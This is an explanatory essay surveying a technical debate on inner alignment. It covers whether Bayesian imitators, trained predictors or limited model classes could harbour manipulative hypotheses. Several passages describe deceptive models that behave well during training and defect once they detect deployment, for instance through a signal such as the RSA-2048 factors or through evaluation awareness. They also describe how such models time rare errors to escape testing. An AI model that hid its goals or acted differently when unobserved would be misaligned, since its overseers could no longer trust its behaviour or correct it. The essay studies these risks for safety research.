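Cohen argues that exact Bayesian inference is slow partly because it considers many absurd hypotheses. A learner that generated only the relevant ones could reach roughly the same posterior weights with much less computation, and should therefore resist manipulation just as well as exact inference would. A learner that overlooked plausible hypotheses might become vulnerable to manipulation, but Cohen expects that it would also become noticeably less intelligent.

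This is less reassuring for the pessimistic agent than for the imitator. A learner could discard all the false models that make the pessimistic agent avoid catastrophes and still predict just as well. The imitator needs its mentor's policy, and losing that policy usually makes predictions less accurate, unless the replacement is a manipulative policy that has so far acted just like the mentor.

Kosoy expects any effective learner, whatever its inner workings, to satisfy a good bound on sample complexity (the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy) relative to some sufficiently rich prior. In that sense, she expects it to approximate Bayesian inference.

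A textbook result shows what such a bound looks like. Suppose that every hypothesis is deterministic, that the true one has prior weight $w$, and that the learner picks some hypothesis with at least that weight which fits $n$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples from the same source is then at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/w)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $w = 2^{-1000}$ and $\delta = 1\%$, about 70,000 examples are enough for an error rate of 1%. The bound doesn't depend on how the learner finds its hypothesis, so gradient descent would satisfy it too if it reliably found hypotheses that fit the data and had enough prior weight. This is why Kosoy sees no sharp line between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

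She acknowledges that someone still has to prove a bound of this kind for the algorithm in question, and then modify the algorithm to abstain when it isn't confident enough, in a way that yields a safety guarantee. Without that modification, a manipulative model could make its permitted 1% of errors on the decisions that matter most.

For the first step, Kosoy looks to mathematicians who are already trying to explain why deep learning works. Until they succeed, one could measure confidence with heuristics, such as checking whether several networks agree, but these would offer no formal guarantee. She regards this gap in the theory as a separate problem, broader than inner alignment. Hubinger thinks most of the danger from AI lies in that gap. He accepts that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but if it amounts to finding the MAP model, he has trouble seeing how to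 get from that model to the top set the imitator needs.

### A learner that abstains

Kosoy also argues that a competitive learner could know when to abstain. Suppose someone runs an evolutionary process to predict a sequence, and it produces a superintelligent mind that predicts well in order to survive, then gives a false prediction at a critical moment. The mind knows this prediction is false. It also knows that more than one plausible hypothesis fits the data, because it is relying on its users being unable to tell that the prediction is false.

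All this knowledge is inside the system. A second learner could form its beliefs by the same method as the manipulative mind, and abstain whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. That rule is not specific to our world, so Kosoy thinks a training method powerful enough to produce the manipulator could probably also produce the abstaining learner.

The argument works for manipulators that plan. It doesn't cover something like the switching hypothesis from the first section, which gets the fourth bit wrong without representing the right answer, so it contains no hidden knowledge for a second learner to use.

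Hubinger's main reply is that the abstaining learner may exist and still be much harder for training to find. The manipulator's weights need not contain any knowledge of deception, since a model that simply thinks up good strategies for its goal can work out the deception while it runs. Kosoy answers that an abstaining learner could work out its own method while running, in the same way. Hubinger then compares two models that have the same planning machinery and differ only in their goals. $M_{\text{al}}$ has the goal its trainers intended, $U_{\text{al}}$, and $M_{\text{dec}}$ has some other goal, $U_{\text{dec}}$. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, then

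$$K(M_{\text{al}})-K(M_{\text{dec}})\approx K(U_{\text{al}})-K(U_{\text{dec}}).$$

Almost any goal will do for the deceptive model, because it behaves well in training for strategic reasons, so its goal can be very simple. The aligned model has to encode everything its trainers want. If that takes 10,000 bits and the deceptive model's goal takes 100, a simplicity prior favours deception by a factor of $2^{9900}$. (The bit counts are invented.)

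Kosoy accepts that this explains how a model can go wrong when its circumstances change after training. But she argues that they would not change under the training method she had proposed, whose goal can be written in one line.

### Training on synthetic worlds

The method starts by generating a large number of artificial worlds from a simplicity prior, for instance by running random programs with a limit on their computing resources. A predictor then has to learn about each world from scratch, so that what it acquires over the whole of training is a way of learning (researchers call this meta-learning). The trainers wrote the worlds, so they can calculate the true probability $q_i$ of each outcome $i$ and compare it with the predictor's probability $p_i$. The reward for a prediction is

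$$R = 1-(1-\delta)\,\max_i\frac{p_i+\epsilon}{q_i+\epsilon},$$

where $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The predictor can also abstain and query the user, for a reward of zero. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the rewards for a choice between two outcomes come out as follows.

| True probability of the first outcome | Predicted probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
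| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.61 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | −89.90 |
| Any | Abstains | 0.00 |

A perfect prediction receives a very small reward, and a confident false one receives a very large penalty. At these settings, a predictor that expects either to be exactly right or to make the worst error should answer only if it puts the chance of that error below about one in 900. The formula identifies the outcome whose probability the predictor has overestimated most. This resembles the pessimistic imitator, which limits how far the probability of any action can exceed the mentor's. Kosoy says the details are probably not quite right and offers the formula as a direction for research.

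Hubinger objects that a network trained on this reward need not end up pursuing it. The imitator considers many policies, and the true one can always trigger a query, but a single trained network has no such check. Kosoy replies that one can measure the network's performance and compare it with the theoretical optimum and with the zero reward for always abstaining. Errors in synthetic worlds harm nobody. If the predictor makes virtually none in the vast majority of them, and our world comes from the same prior, it is very unlikely to make any here.

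One could also search for worlds in which the predictor fails and train it on those. Hubinger answers that a deceptive model could behave well until it receives a signal its trainers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to code-breakers. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but the trainers have no practical way to find them.

Kosoy thinks it is unnecessary to find every rare failure. If the predictor is to run for a time $t$ after deployment, one can run it for the same time in each of $n$ synthetic worlds, which by her estimate reduces the probability of failure to about $1/n$. She gives no derivation, but there is a simple one if the test worlds are new and the predictor no longer changes. Let $f$ be the probability that it fails in a randomly drawn world. The probability that it passes all $n$ tests and then fails in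 the next world is $f(1-f)^n$, which is at most about $0.37/n$ for any $f$. After a thousand tests that is less than 0.04%. Kosoy admits that the testing would take a prohibitive amount of computation, though not an exponential amount. Reducing the probability to one in a million for a system meant to run for ten years would take several million simulated years.

### Whether the predictor can tell that training is over

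The estimate assumes that deployment is one more draw from the prior. Hubinger accepts that testing could deal with a model that fails at random, but he worries about one that fails only when it recognizes deployment. He argues that any competitive system will need access to internet text, from which it could learn what year it is, whether anyone has factored RSA-2048 and how closely people are supervising it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when testers asked it afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. That supports Hubinger's expectation about current models, which learn from real text, but it doesn't test Kosoy's proposal, in which the predictor sees nothing of our world before deployment.

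Kosoy asks how such a predictor could detect the difference. It was trained on one random world after another, and if realizability holds, the real world is just the next one. She therefore thinks Hubinger must be doubting realizability. Cohen's proofs also assume it, so the objection would be to that shared assumption and have little to do with deep learning. Hubinger at first said that realizability didn't help, since a deceptive model could still have more prior weight than the correct one. After Kosoy explained that she meant treating the real world as a sample from the prior, he agreed that "that's where the difficulty is" and seriously questioned whether that assumption could hold in practice.

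How much her assumption demands depends on the prior weight of our world, $w$. Let $f$ again be the failure probability averaged over the prior, and $f^*$ the failure probability in our world. Our world contributes $w f^*$ to the average, so

$$f^* \le \frac{f}{w}.$$

If the prior expressed everything we know about which world we are in, the average $f$ would be the right number to use. Anyone who doubts the prior needs the bound on $f^*$. With $w$ at one in a million, guaranteeing that $f^*$ is below 1% requires $f$ below $10^{-8}$, which takes at least tens of millions of test runs to establish. With $w=2^{-1000}$, no feasible number of runs is enough, and a predictor that misbehaves only on input as specific as our internet would almost certainly pass every test.

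A tiny prior weight on the mentor's policy causes a different problem for the ideal imitator, which may then need its mentor nearly all the time. With $\alpha=\delta w$, where $w$ is now the weight of that policy, the bound on the imitator's queries grows roughly as $1/w^4$. Its safety bound for each action still holds, however small $w$ is, whereas the trained predictor has no comparable protection. Kosoy is right that both depend on realizability, but her predictor needs a stronger form of it to be safe.

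Hubinger also doubts that a predictor trained on synthetic worlds could accomplish much in the real one, because successful network designs suit the kinds of data common in our world. He expects that later training on real data would swamp the effects of the synthetic training. Kosoy replies that deep learning works well when data are plentiful, and that synthetic worlds could supply enough for it to discover a more efficient way of learning. Kosoy adds that if our world has special features that matter for learning, developers could build them into the prior. That may be so, but if developers do have to train on real data, they give the predictor the clues that Hubinger is worried about.

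### A proof about the trained predictor

More recent work tries to prove something about the trained system directly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026) describes a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The network learns from a fixed set of data in which most texts appear as claims that somebody made, and only things like direct measurements and proven statements count as facts. Training rewards closeness to the exact posterior and does not depend on what happened after anyone used a prediction.

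Before the system releases an answer, the same network also predicts how likely a specified harm would be if the system answered and if it abstained. If answering raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by more than a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind this guard. Bengio and colleagues sort possible predictors into bands by training loss and ask what share of the untrained networks in each band is dangerous. They argue that this share is tiny, because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Training never rewards predictions for their consequences, so nothing in it directly favours those few predictors over others with the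 same loss. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one doesn't require exact posterior weights.

How rare the coordinated errors are depends on what produces them. If a predictor had to make 100 independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of making them all would be $10^{-100}$. But a single goal combined with an ability to plan could produce all 100 together. Hubinger made a similar point when he said that a simple structure can lead to complicated deception. The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare, and Bengio and colleagues support this assumption with arguments about how many separate failures a given harm would require.

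The paper's guarantee is also relative to the posterior. It doesn't cover dangers that the exact posterior would miss, mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. The paper gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

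## The view that training methods remove what the proofs need

Hubinger's doubts about Kosoy's proposals come from a more general objection. In his view, the ideal Bayesian learner is safe because it is inefficient. It tracks how well each of a massive number of hypotheses predicts, so the true one can always block a bad action. Developers will want a more efficient method however much computing power they have. Hubinger expects them to use gradient descent, which adjusts a single model and never compares it with the rest. Practical training would then leave out the comparison that the proofs depend on.

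### One path instead of a comparison

Gradient descent is a local search that starts from random parameters and changes the model slightly at each step. It only reaches whichever well-behaved model is easiest to find. Hubinger accepts that the space of possible networks probably includes essentially every model a human could think of, but a correct model elsewhere in the space gives no protection if the search doesn't reach it.

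The boxed agent also acts on a single model, but it chooses that model by comparing all of them exactly, and Lemma 1 depends on that comparison. If a local search reaches a model that predicts well but uses more memory than the true model, the true model's higher prior probability makes no difference, because the search never compares the two.

Suppose again that an accurate model has posterior weight 0.8, a manipulative one has 0.2, and both fit the training data. Suppose also that gradient descent reaches the manipulative model from 90% of random starting points (an invented figure).

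| How the learner chooses its model | Probability that it chooses the manipulative one |
|---|---|
| Exact comparison, highest weight wins | 0 |
| One random draw in proportion to weight | 0.2 |
| Gradient descent from a random start | 0.9 |

If these were two policies, a pessimistic imitator with $\alpha = 0.1$ would keep both, and the accurate one would limit the probability of every action.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent really departs so far from a random draw. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of the method, which uses a small random batch of data at each step. For each experiment they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points, and stopped each one once it classified all the training examples correctly. They counted how often each pattern of answers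 on a test set came up. They then compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, which here is the probability that random parameters give that pattern if they fit the training data. (They estimated the posterior with an approximation for very wide networks.)

The two agreed closely on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews, even though the posterior probabilities of different patterns varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The optimizer and batch size had only small effects. This supports Kosoy's view that there is no sharp line between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

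However, the experiment treats two networks as the same if they give the same answers on the test set, so a manipulative model that answers correctly there and errs elsewhere would be counted as the same as an accurate one. Even if training matched the exact posterior perfectly, the learner would only move from the last row of the table to the middle one, because it would still be a single network that acts without being compared with the others.

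### When training misses the better model

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of a guarantee that holds for the best model but not for the trained one. Their training objective for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the correct answers with its help. They proved that, as the networks' resources grow, a model that minimizes this objective compresses any data as well as the best combination of a short program and its predictions, up to a constant. A learner that found the minimum would therefore come close to choosing the MAP model under a universal prior.

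They tried the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One network started from parameters they had worked out by hand, and the others started from random parameters.

| Starting point and objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, new objective | about 870 | 100% | 100% |
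| Random, new objective | about 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Random, ordinary objective | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |

The hand-built network scores about 2.8 million bits better on the new objective, so an exact comparison would select it. Gradient descent found nothing close to it. Shaw and colleagues suspect this is partly because their adjustable prior collapses during training, and they suggest trying other optimization methods. The task is also very small. The networks that training found were merely bad at long strings, so the experiment gives no reason to think that local search favours manipulative models, and a search that misses good models may miss manipulative ones too.

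In principle, the noise in SGD can free a search that gets stuck. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD eventually samples from a tempered posterior, in which a temperature $T$ controls how strongly better models dominate. The steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the data set, and the noise must change slowly as the parameters change.

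The word "eventually" is important here. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that two limits may give different results. If $t$ is training time, they are

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{T\to 0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lim_{T\to 0}\,\lim_{t\to\infty}.$$

On the left, the noise goes to zero first, and training can stay forever in a local minimum, where every small change makes the score worse. On the right, training runs forever at each positive temperature, so it always escapes. By a standard estimate from physics, the time to cross a barrier of height $\Delta$ at temperature $T$ grows like $e^{\Delta/T}$. For a barrier fifty times the temperature, that factor is about $5\times10^{21}$.

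Real training runs are much shorter than that. According to *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), networks have many competing valleys of good solutions, and several studies have found that training settles key properties of the final network long before it converges. This is compatible with the results of Mingard and colleagues, who sampled by starting afresh many times rather than running one network for a very long time. The optimizer matters too. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026), a method that also uses the curvature of the landscape reached deeper minima than SGD when it was allowed to fit the training data extensively.

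### Two planners with different objectives

Hubinger needs a further argument to show that the easiest model to find would be a dangerous one, so he compares an aligned planner with a deceptive one. The description length of each is roughly $K(W)+K(S)+K(U)$, where $W$ is its world-model, $S$ its search procedure and $U$ its objective. The first two terms are the same for both, and the deceptive planner has a shorter objective, so its total description is shorter.

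The sum includes a full description of $U$ from scratch, but $W$ may already contain some of the necessary information. AI alignment researcher Abram Demski makes a related point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). If the world contains agents with goals, an accurate model of it already has to describe goals and planning, so describing these for a manipulator takes almost no extra bits. The same could be true of an aligned planner, because a world-model that predicts the mentor well may already represent what the mentor wants, and the objective then only has to point to it. In the earlier example, the aligned objective took 10,000 bits and the deceptive one 100. If a pointer takes 150 bits, the deceptive planner's advantage falls from a factor of $2^{9900}$ to $2^{50}$. That is still about a million billion, but the true numbers could also favour the aligned planner.

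Gradient descent may not find the shorter model, even when the difference in length is large. In the parity experiment, training missed the network with by far the shorter description. Hubinger's argument also depends on short models being easy for training to reach, which the toy comparison doesn't address.

If the comparison is right, it is also a problem for exact methods. Suppose a manipulative policy outweighs the mentor's by a factor of $2^{9900}$ and has so far acted just like it. A learner that finds the MAP policy exactly will choose the manipulative one. A pessimistic imitator would need an $\alpha$ of $2^{-9900}$ or less to keep the mentor's policy in its top set. The ideal imitator could in principle use an $\alpha$ that small, but a learner that holds only one model cannot.

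Kosoy's reply was that the argument needs a shift between training and deployment. One can see why by asking when the deceptive planner would misbehave. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to training being over, $G$ what it would gain by misbehaving if so, and $L$ what it would lose if training were still going on and corrected it. It misbehaves when

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

If $L$ is a hundred times $G$, $p$ must be above 0.99. If the planner's input contains no clue about which phase it is in, $p$ is the same in both phases, so a planner that would misbehave after training also misbehaves during it, where the trainers can see. Kosoy is therefore right that a simpler objective alone does not make the planner dangerous after training. The planner also needs evidence that training has ended, which her synthetic worlds would leave out but ordinary training data may well contain.

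### Where the hypotheses come from

Cohen responds to the argument about local search by questioning how intelligent such a learner could be. People think of many hypotheses and design experiments to decide between them, and even in conversation they notice when a remark could mean two things and ask which is right. A learner that settled for the easiest model could do none of this. He also thinks that a rule like "the next model must be close to the last one" would be of little help to any search good enough for general intelligence. Cohen argues that gradient descent isn't a viable route to general intelligence if it is as narrow as Hubinger claims, and that if it is viable, we can expect it to consider any model that a human could.

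Hubinger granted that a sufficiently competent search might avoid the problem, but he doubted that training processes would be that competent. He also argued that they don't need to be in order to produce a generally intelligent predictor, since evolution produced people without being one itself. Similarly, gradient descent might find a network that can do science even if it can't do science itself. He pointed to its results by 2021 in image classification, language modelling and complex video games.

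Cohen replied that producing general intelligence will take a process much more efficient than evolution. But he could also imagine gradient descent training a network to direct its own attention, so that the network generates and compares very different models of the world each time it runs. He argued that such a network should still consider any model a human would.

He may be right, but that would not restore the protection in his proofs. In the pessimistic imitator, a fixed rule combines the policies in the top set, and no policy can change the rule. In the network Cohen describes, the same trained parameters determine both which models it considers and what it does with them. A deceptive planner would also consider the accurate model, because it needs that model to work out when deception would benefit it. Considering many hypotheses makes a network more capable, but makes it safer only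 if training has also produced a rule for deferring to the mentor when the hypotheses disagree, as in Kosoy's proposal for a learner that abstains.

### The missing error bounds

Cohen conceded much of this point. His method uses error bounds to control manipulative hypotheses, and he said neural networks lack such bounds, which makes them a much harder setting. He suggested that Gated Linear Networks, which learn without backpropagating errors from layer to layer and do have proper bounds, might be a safer building block. Hubinger agreed with nearly all of this but was unsure whether Gated Linear Networks would help.

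A bound can become far weaker even without neural networks, because the learner uses one hypothesis at a time. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen explained that the error bound for a full Bayesian mixture grows with the logarithm of $1/w$, where $w$ is the truth's prior weight, while the bound for the MAP model grows with $1/w$. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of about one in a million, and nearly a million rivals each have slightly more. Each rival makes one error, at a different step. The first MAP model errs at the first step and is replaced by another rival, which errs at the second, and so on. The learner could make close to a million errors, whereas the mixture's total excess score is at most 20 bits.

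Cohen thinks this case is preposterous in the real world. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the models with more weight than the true one to predict it wrongly. As long as this continues, the number of these models keeps halving, and the errors stay close to the logarithmic bound. He allows that this might end once the remaining models can all predict correctly and err only on purpose. A manipulative model would be in that group, so his reply applies better to ordinary mistakes than to deliberate ones.

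His remark that neural networks lack error bounds also needs some qualification. Shaw and colleagues note that methods for compressing networks have led to tighter bounds. But such bounds limit the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data, whereas Cohen's proofs require bounds that hold while the learner's own actions change what it sees next.

Kosoy sees the missing guarantees as a problem with deep learning in general, whereas Hubinger is most concerned about deceptive models. Demski points out that we can treat a treacherous turn as a failure to generalize, since a strong enough guarantee of accuracy on new data would rule it out whatever its cause. But here again, a manipulator can choose when to make its errors. Suppose a system makes one error in a million decisions. An error usually does 1 unit of harm, but on one decision in each million it does a billion.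 If errors fall at random, the expected harm per million decisions is about 1,000 units. If the system saves its one error for the critical decision, the harm is a billion units. Demski therefore suggests weighting errors by their importance, but that requires a guarantee about rare events, and we can learn little about those from averages.

Commenting on Demski's post, one reader argued that the prior implicit in neural networks could be malign even if the universal prior were not. Demski answered that in that case he would argue strongly for approximating the universal prior more directly, but he admitted that abandoning neural networks would mean "giving up a lot".

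### Effects outside the predictions

In all three of Cohen's constructions, a hypothesis can affect the world only through the probabilities it gives. Running a hypothesis on a real computer also takes time, uses power and depends on hardware that can fail, so it may have effects that no theorem about the hypothesis's predictions covers. The boxed agent's proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, but this assumption doesn't exclude side effects of the agent's own calculations.

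Demski lists dangerous manipulation of hardware as a separate concern. Kosoy uses the term "Cartesian daemons" for manipulators that act only through a system's intended inputs and outputs, and "non-Cartesian daemons" for those that do not. More accurate posterior weights offer no protection against non-Cartesian daemons, which could do damage while the machine is still calculating the weights. The ideal learner may even be more vulnerable to them than a trained network, because it runs every hypothesis, including manipulative ones.

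Queries can also have side effects. Demski worries that a manipulative hypothesis could force a query at a moment when asking does harm. In his example, a self-driving car asks for help just when it has to swerve. The imitator's proof assumes fairness, which excludes such cases because a delay that leads to a crash would violate it.

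## The view that limited models are too small to hide a manipulator

Hubinger and Demski worry about learners whose models could contain almost anything. Many practical systems use models that can express far less, which may make them safer than the ideal agent. The manipulators in Christiano's original argument need a whole simulated universe and an enormous number of simulated years to evolve. They could not arise in a model that has only a few kilobytes of memory or must answer within a second. Replacing the universal prior with a small set of hypotheses might therefore eliminate the manipulators as well as the excess computation.

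The small set may also leave out the true model, which the proofs for all three of Cohen's constructions assume it contains. Shrinking the set helps only if it excludes the manipulators before the honest models we need.

### Whether the honest part is simpler than the whole

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's best guess was that an honest model takes fewer bits to specify than an effective manipulative one. He reasoned that a manipulative model has to compute the truth, or it would predict badly and lose weight, and that it also has to compute when and how to deviate. The part that computes the truth is itself a model, and Cohen thought it must be simpler because it leaves out the rest.

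Christiano replied that part of a program can be more complicated than the whole. To use invented numbers, suppose the truth is a simulation of a human that takes a billion bits to write out, and a 10,000-bit program $X$ can find it by a search. The program "run $X$, treat its output as a program, and run that" contains the simulation as a part but is about a hundred thousand times shorter.

An honest model could use the same trick. It too could run $X$, run the result and never deviate. Christiano expected this answer and said that the whole difficulty lies there. If $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, then

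$$K(\text{honest}) \le K(\text{manipulative}) + c,$$

where $c$ is the number of bits it takes to turn the manipulative model into one that always reports its real prediction. If the deviation is a separate piece of code, one can delete it, and $c$ is close to zero or negative. But the model may consist of a single planner that predicts correctly only because doing so serves its goal. Then there is nothing to delete. The extra instructions have to locate the planner's beliefs and print those instead of its chosen output, and nobody knows how many bits that takes.

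Even a small $c$ could matter. Christiano imagined models a trillion bits long and said it would not surprise him if the honest one were 100 bits longer than the manipulative one. That difference is one part in ten billion of the total length, but it gives the manipulative model $2^{100}$ times the prior weight, or about $10^{30}$. Cohen pointed out that a single manipulative model, whatever its prior weight, leads to only one query, because that query exposes it. Christiano answered that there would be many such models. Anyone can pad a short program with useless bits, so a model 100 bits shorter than the honest one has around $2^{100}$ variants that are no longer than the honest one, and each could deviate at a different moment. Cohen was not sure that programs could be padded without a penalty.

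A sketch by Kosoy in the same discussion shows what depends on this. She considered a predictor that knows an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the combined prior weight of all manipulative hypotheses and a lower limit $\delta$ on the weight of the truth. It queries whenever the manipulative hypotheses could have decided the outcome. If all hypotheses are deterministic, the total number of queries is roughly

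$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

A ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ of 1,000 means an ordinary amount of supervision. With a ratio of $2^{100}$, the mentor would never be finished.

Cohen mainly expected the simplest model to be honest, and said he worked on manipulative models in case he was wrong. Christiano thought Cohen was clearly wrong about unlimited models, because planners who evolve in a universe with simple physics would dominate. He thought Cohen was probably also wrong about smaller models, in which little evolution or selection can take place, but said it would be good for someone to think about that case more seriously.

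### What a context tree can express

At least one practical system has models limited enough for us to answer the question. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built what they describe in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW because it samples possible futures with a Monte Carlo method and predicts them with context tree weighting.

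Each of its hypotheses is a prediction suffix tree. To predict the next bit, the tree takes one branch according to the most recent bit, another according to the bit before that, and so on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf stores how often a zero and how often a one have followed this particular context. If it has counted $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a one with probability

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

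After a thousand ones and no zeros, that is 0.9995.

Larger trees get less prior weight, and the agent averages over every tree up to a maximum depth $D$. There are 5 such trees at depth two and 458,330 at depth five, and the number roughly squares with each further level. The agent never lists them. It keeps one large tree containing all the counts and calculates a value $P_n$ for every node $n$, starting at the leaves:

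$$P_n = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits seen in context $n$, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two longer contexts below it. The first term covers trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that branch further. The value at the top is the exact Bayesian average over all the trees. Each new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so this system can maintain the exact posterior weights that Cohen's proofs require with very little computation.

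Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent can listen before it chooses, though it hears correctly only 85% of the time. In another, it plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it. The largest task was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. They let the agent learn with some random exploration, then turned this off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison they ran.

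They also proved that the predictions converge if the environment follows a fixed rule that depends only on a limited number of recent steps and $D$ is large enough to cover those steps. The total expected squared error then grows only logarithmically with time.

### Why a tree has no room for a planner

A tree looks up a context and reads two counts, one of the zeros and one of the ones that have followed it. It has no loop for searching through plans, nowhere to store a goal, and no clock for timing a change in its predictions. Once a leaf has counted a thousand ones, the tree can't suddenly predict a zero in that context.

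A large enough tree could list all of a planner's answers, one context at a time, without doing any planning. But the prior makes a tree less probable with every branch it adds. Encoding a tree that covers a million contexts takes between one and two million bits, even if a very short program could generate the same list. Xu and Hubinger both rely on a short description of a universe or a goal producing complicated behaviour with almost no extra bits. Trees lack this advantage because they have to encode the behaviour itself.

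The counting rule is equivalent to averaging over every fixed probability a leaf could have. Some combinations of these probabilities are right in common contexts and badly wrong in a rare one, so the class contains something like the switching hypothesis from the first section. However, the prior treats each leaf separately and gives equal weight to errors of the same size in either direction. The agent can still be dangerously wrong about a context it has rarely seen, but its errors are not coordinated to serve a goal.

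But trees can't represent much else. In the Pacman task, one step takes 26 bits to record (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), and the trees look back 96 bits, which is less than four moves. Whether there is still food in a corridor may depend on where Pacman went a hundred moves ago, so the true rules of the game are not in the model class. In ordinary text, 96 bits is twelve letters. No tree of that depth can represent the policy of a mentor who writes in sentences, so a pessimistic imitator that used such trees would not have its guarantee.

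### Penalties for running time

A designer could allow arbitrary programs but penalize slow ones. A simple version gives a program $p$ that runs for $t$ steps a prior weight proportional to $2^{-|p|}/t$, which amounts to a total cost in bits of

$$|p| + \log_2 t.$$

Each doubling of the running time adds a one-bit penalty. This weakens Christiano's example of a short program that finds a longer one. If $X$ finds an $n$-bit program by trying all possibilities, it needs up to $2^n$ attempts, so the time penalty is about as large as the saving in length. A cleverer search is still worthwhile. If it finds a 1,000-bit program in $10^{15}$ steps, the time penalty is only 50 bits.

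The logarithm also keeps the penalty small for very long computations, where we would most like it to be large. Simulating a universe for $10^{120}$ steps adds about 400 bits to the penalty. In Xu's estimate, the evidence that someone is making an important decision with the universal prior fills at least a megabyte, or 8 million bits, so a hypothesis that explains this evidence a little more briefly could easily make up for those 400 bits.

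A fixed limit is much stricter. A program that may take at most $10^{12}$ steps per prediction surely can't contain the evolution of a civilization. But it can contain a planner built into the program from the start, since chess programs plan well in far fewer steps. This is the case Christiano wanted someone to study. The planner now takes up bits in the program and time on every prediction, which helps Cohen's argument. But Demski pointed out that an accurate model of a world with people has to describe planning anyway, and a manipulative model can reuse that description.

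A more basic obstacle is that a human mentor makes plans, so any class that contains the mentor's exact policy contains at least one planner. A class small enough to exclude all planners would therefore violate the imitator's realizability assumption. It is also hard to think of a natural limit on time or memory that would admit this planner and no others.

Limits on computation may even favour models that reason. Christiano suggested that the simplest good predictor that can run on a real computer would probably reason about which aspects of reality matter for its predictions and concentrate on those. He noted that the world doesn't work like that, so such a predictor would differ from the truth by being more like an agent. Kosoy answered that the right kind of limited hypothesis would describe only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle and leave the rest open.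 She had ideas for finding such hypotheses but no finished algorithm.

### A prior with two parts

Kosoy also proposed a prior that limits computation in only one part of a hypothesis. She divides a hypothesis into physics, which produces a world, and bridge rules, which select the data the agent sees from that world. The physics comes from a simplicity prior with no time limit. The bridge rules come from a random finite-state machine, which runs quickly but may take many bits to describe, and the prior favours machines with many states.

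The proposal is a response to the argument that persuaded Wyeth. According to that argument, a hypothesis describing a universe full of interested reasoners saves bits because it needs less information to specify where the data come from. The saving disappears if the prior allows every hypothesis a generous amount of such information.

Christiano objected that the allowance could be abused. If the physics were a giant universe that runs every possible program, the bridge rules could select one of them without a penalty for its length. Kosoy replied that to select a program of $n$ bits, the machine must contain a particular part with on the order of $n$ states. A random machine with $m$ states contains that part with probability roughly $m^{-n}$, which is far less than the probability of $2^{-n}$ that the program would have as the physics. With $n=100$ and $m=1{,}000$, the two probabilities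 are $10^{-300}$ and about $10^{-30}$.

This addresses that particular abuse, but Christiano still worried that any flaw in a hand-written prior would give an attacker an opening. Kosoy was more optimistic. She argued that reasoners who evolve in universes that a flawed prior favours will tend to share its bias and target other universes of the same kind, so most flaws would not help them against the true hypothesis. That seems reasonable for broad biases, but it is less convincing for flaws that intelligent reasoners could find by thinking about how someone else might have written a prior.

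### No computable predictor covers every computable world

Any limit a designer chooses will exclude some worlds that a computer could simulate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which the forecast gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor loses at least one bit on it at every step, which is no better than random guessing.

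The sequence can look ordinary. Suppose we apply the procedure to the counting rule above, without any context, and choose zero whenever the forecast is exactly one half. The first forecast is one half, so the first bit is 0. The rule then assigns probability 0.25 to a one, so the second bit is 1. That brings the forecast back to one half, and the sequence continues as 010101 forever. The pattern is obvious, but a predictor that only counts zeros and ones never detects it. A tree that looks back one bit learns it at once. However, for any given depth, another sequence defeats the average over all trees of that depth.

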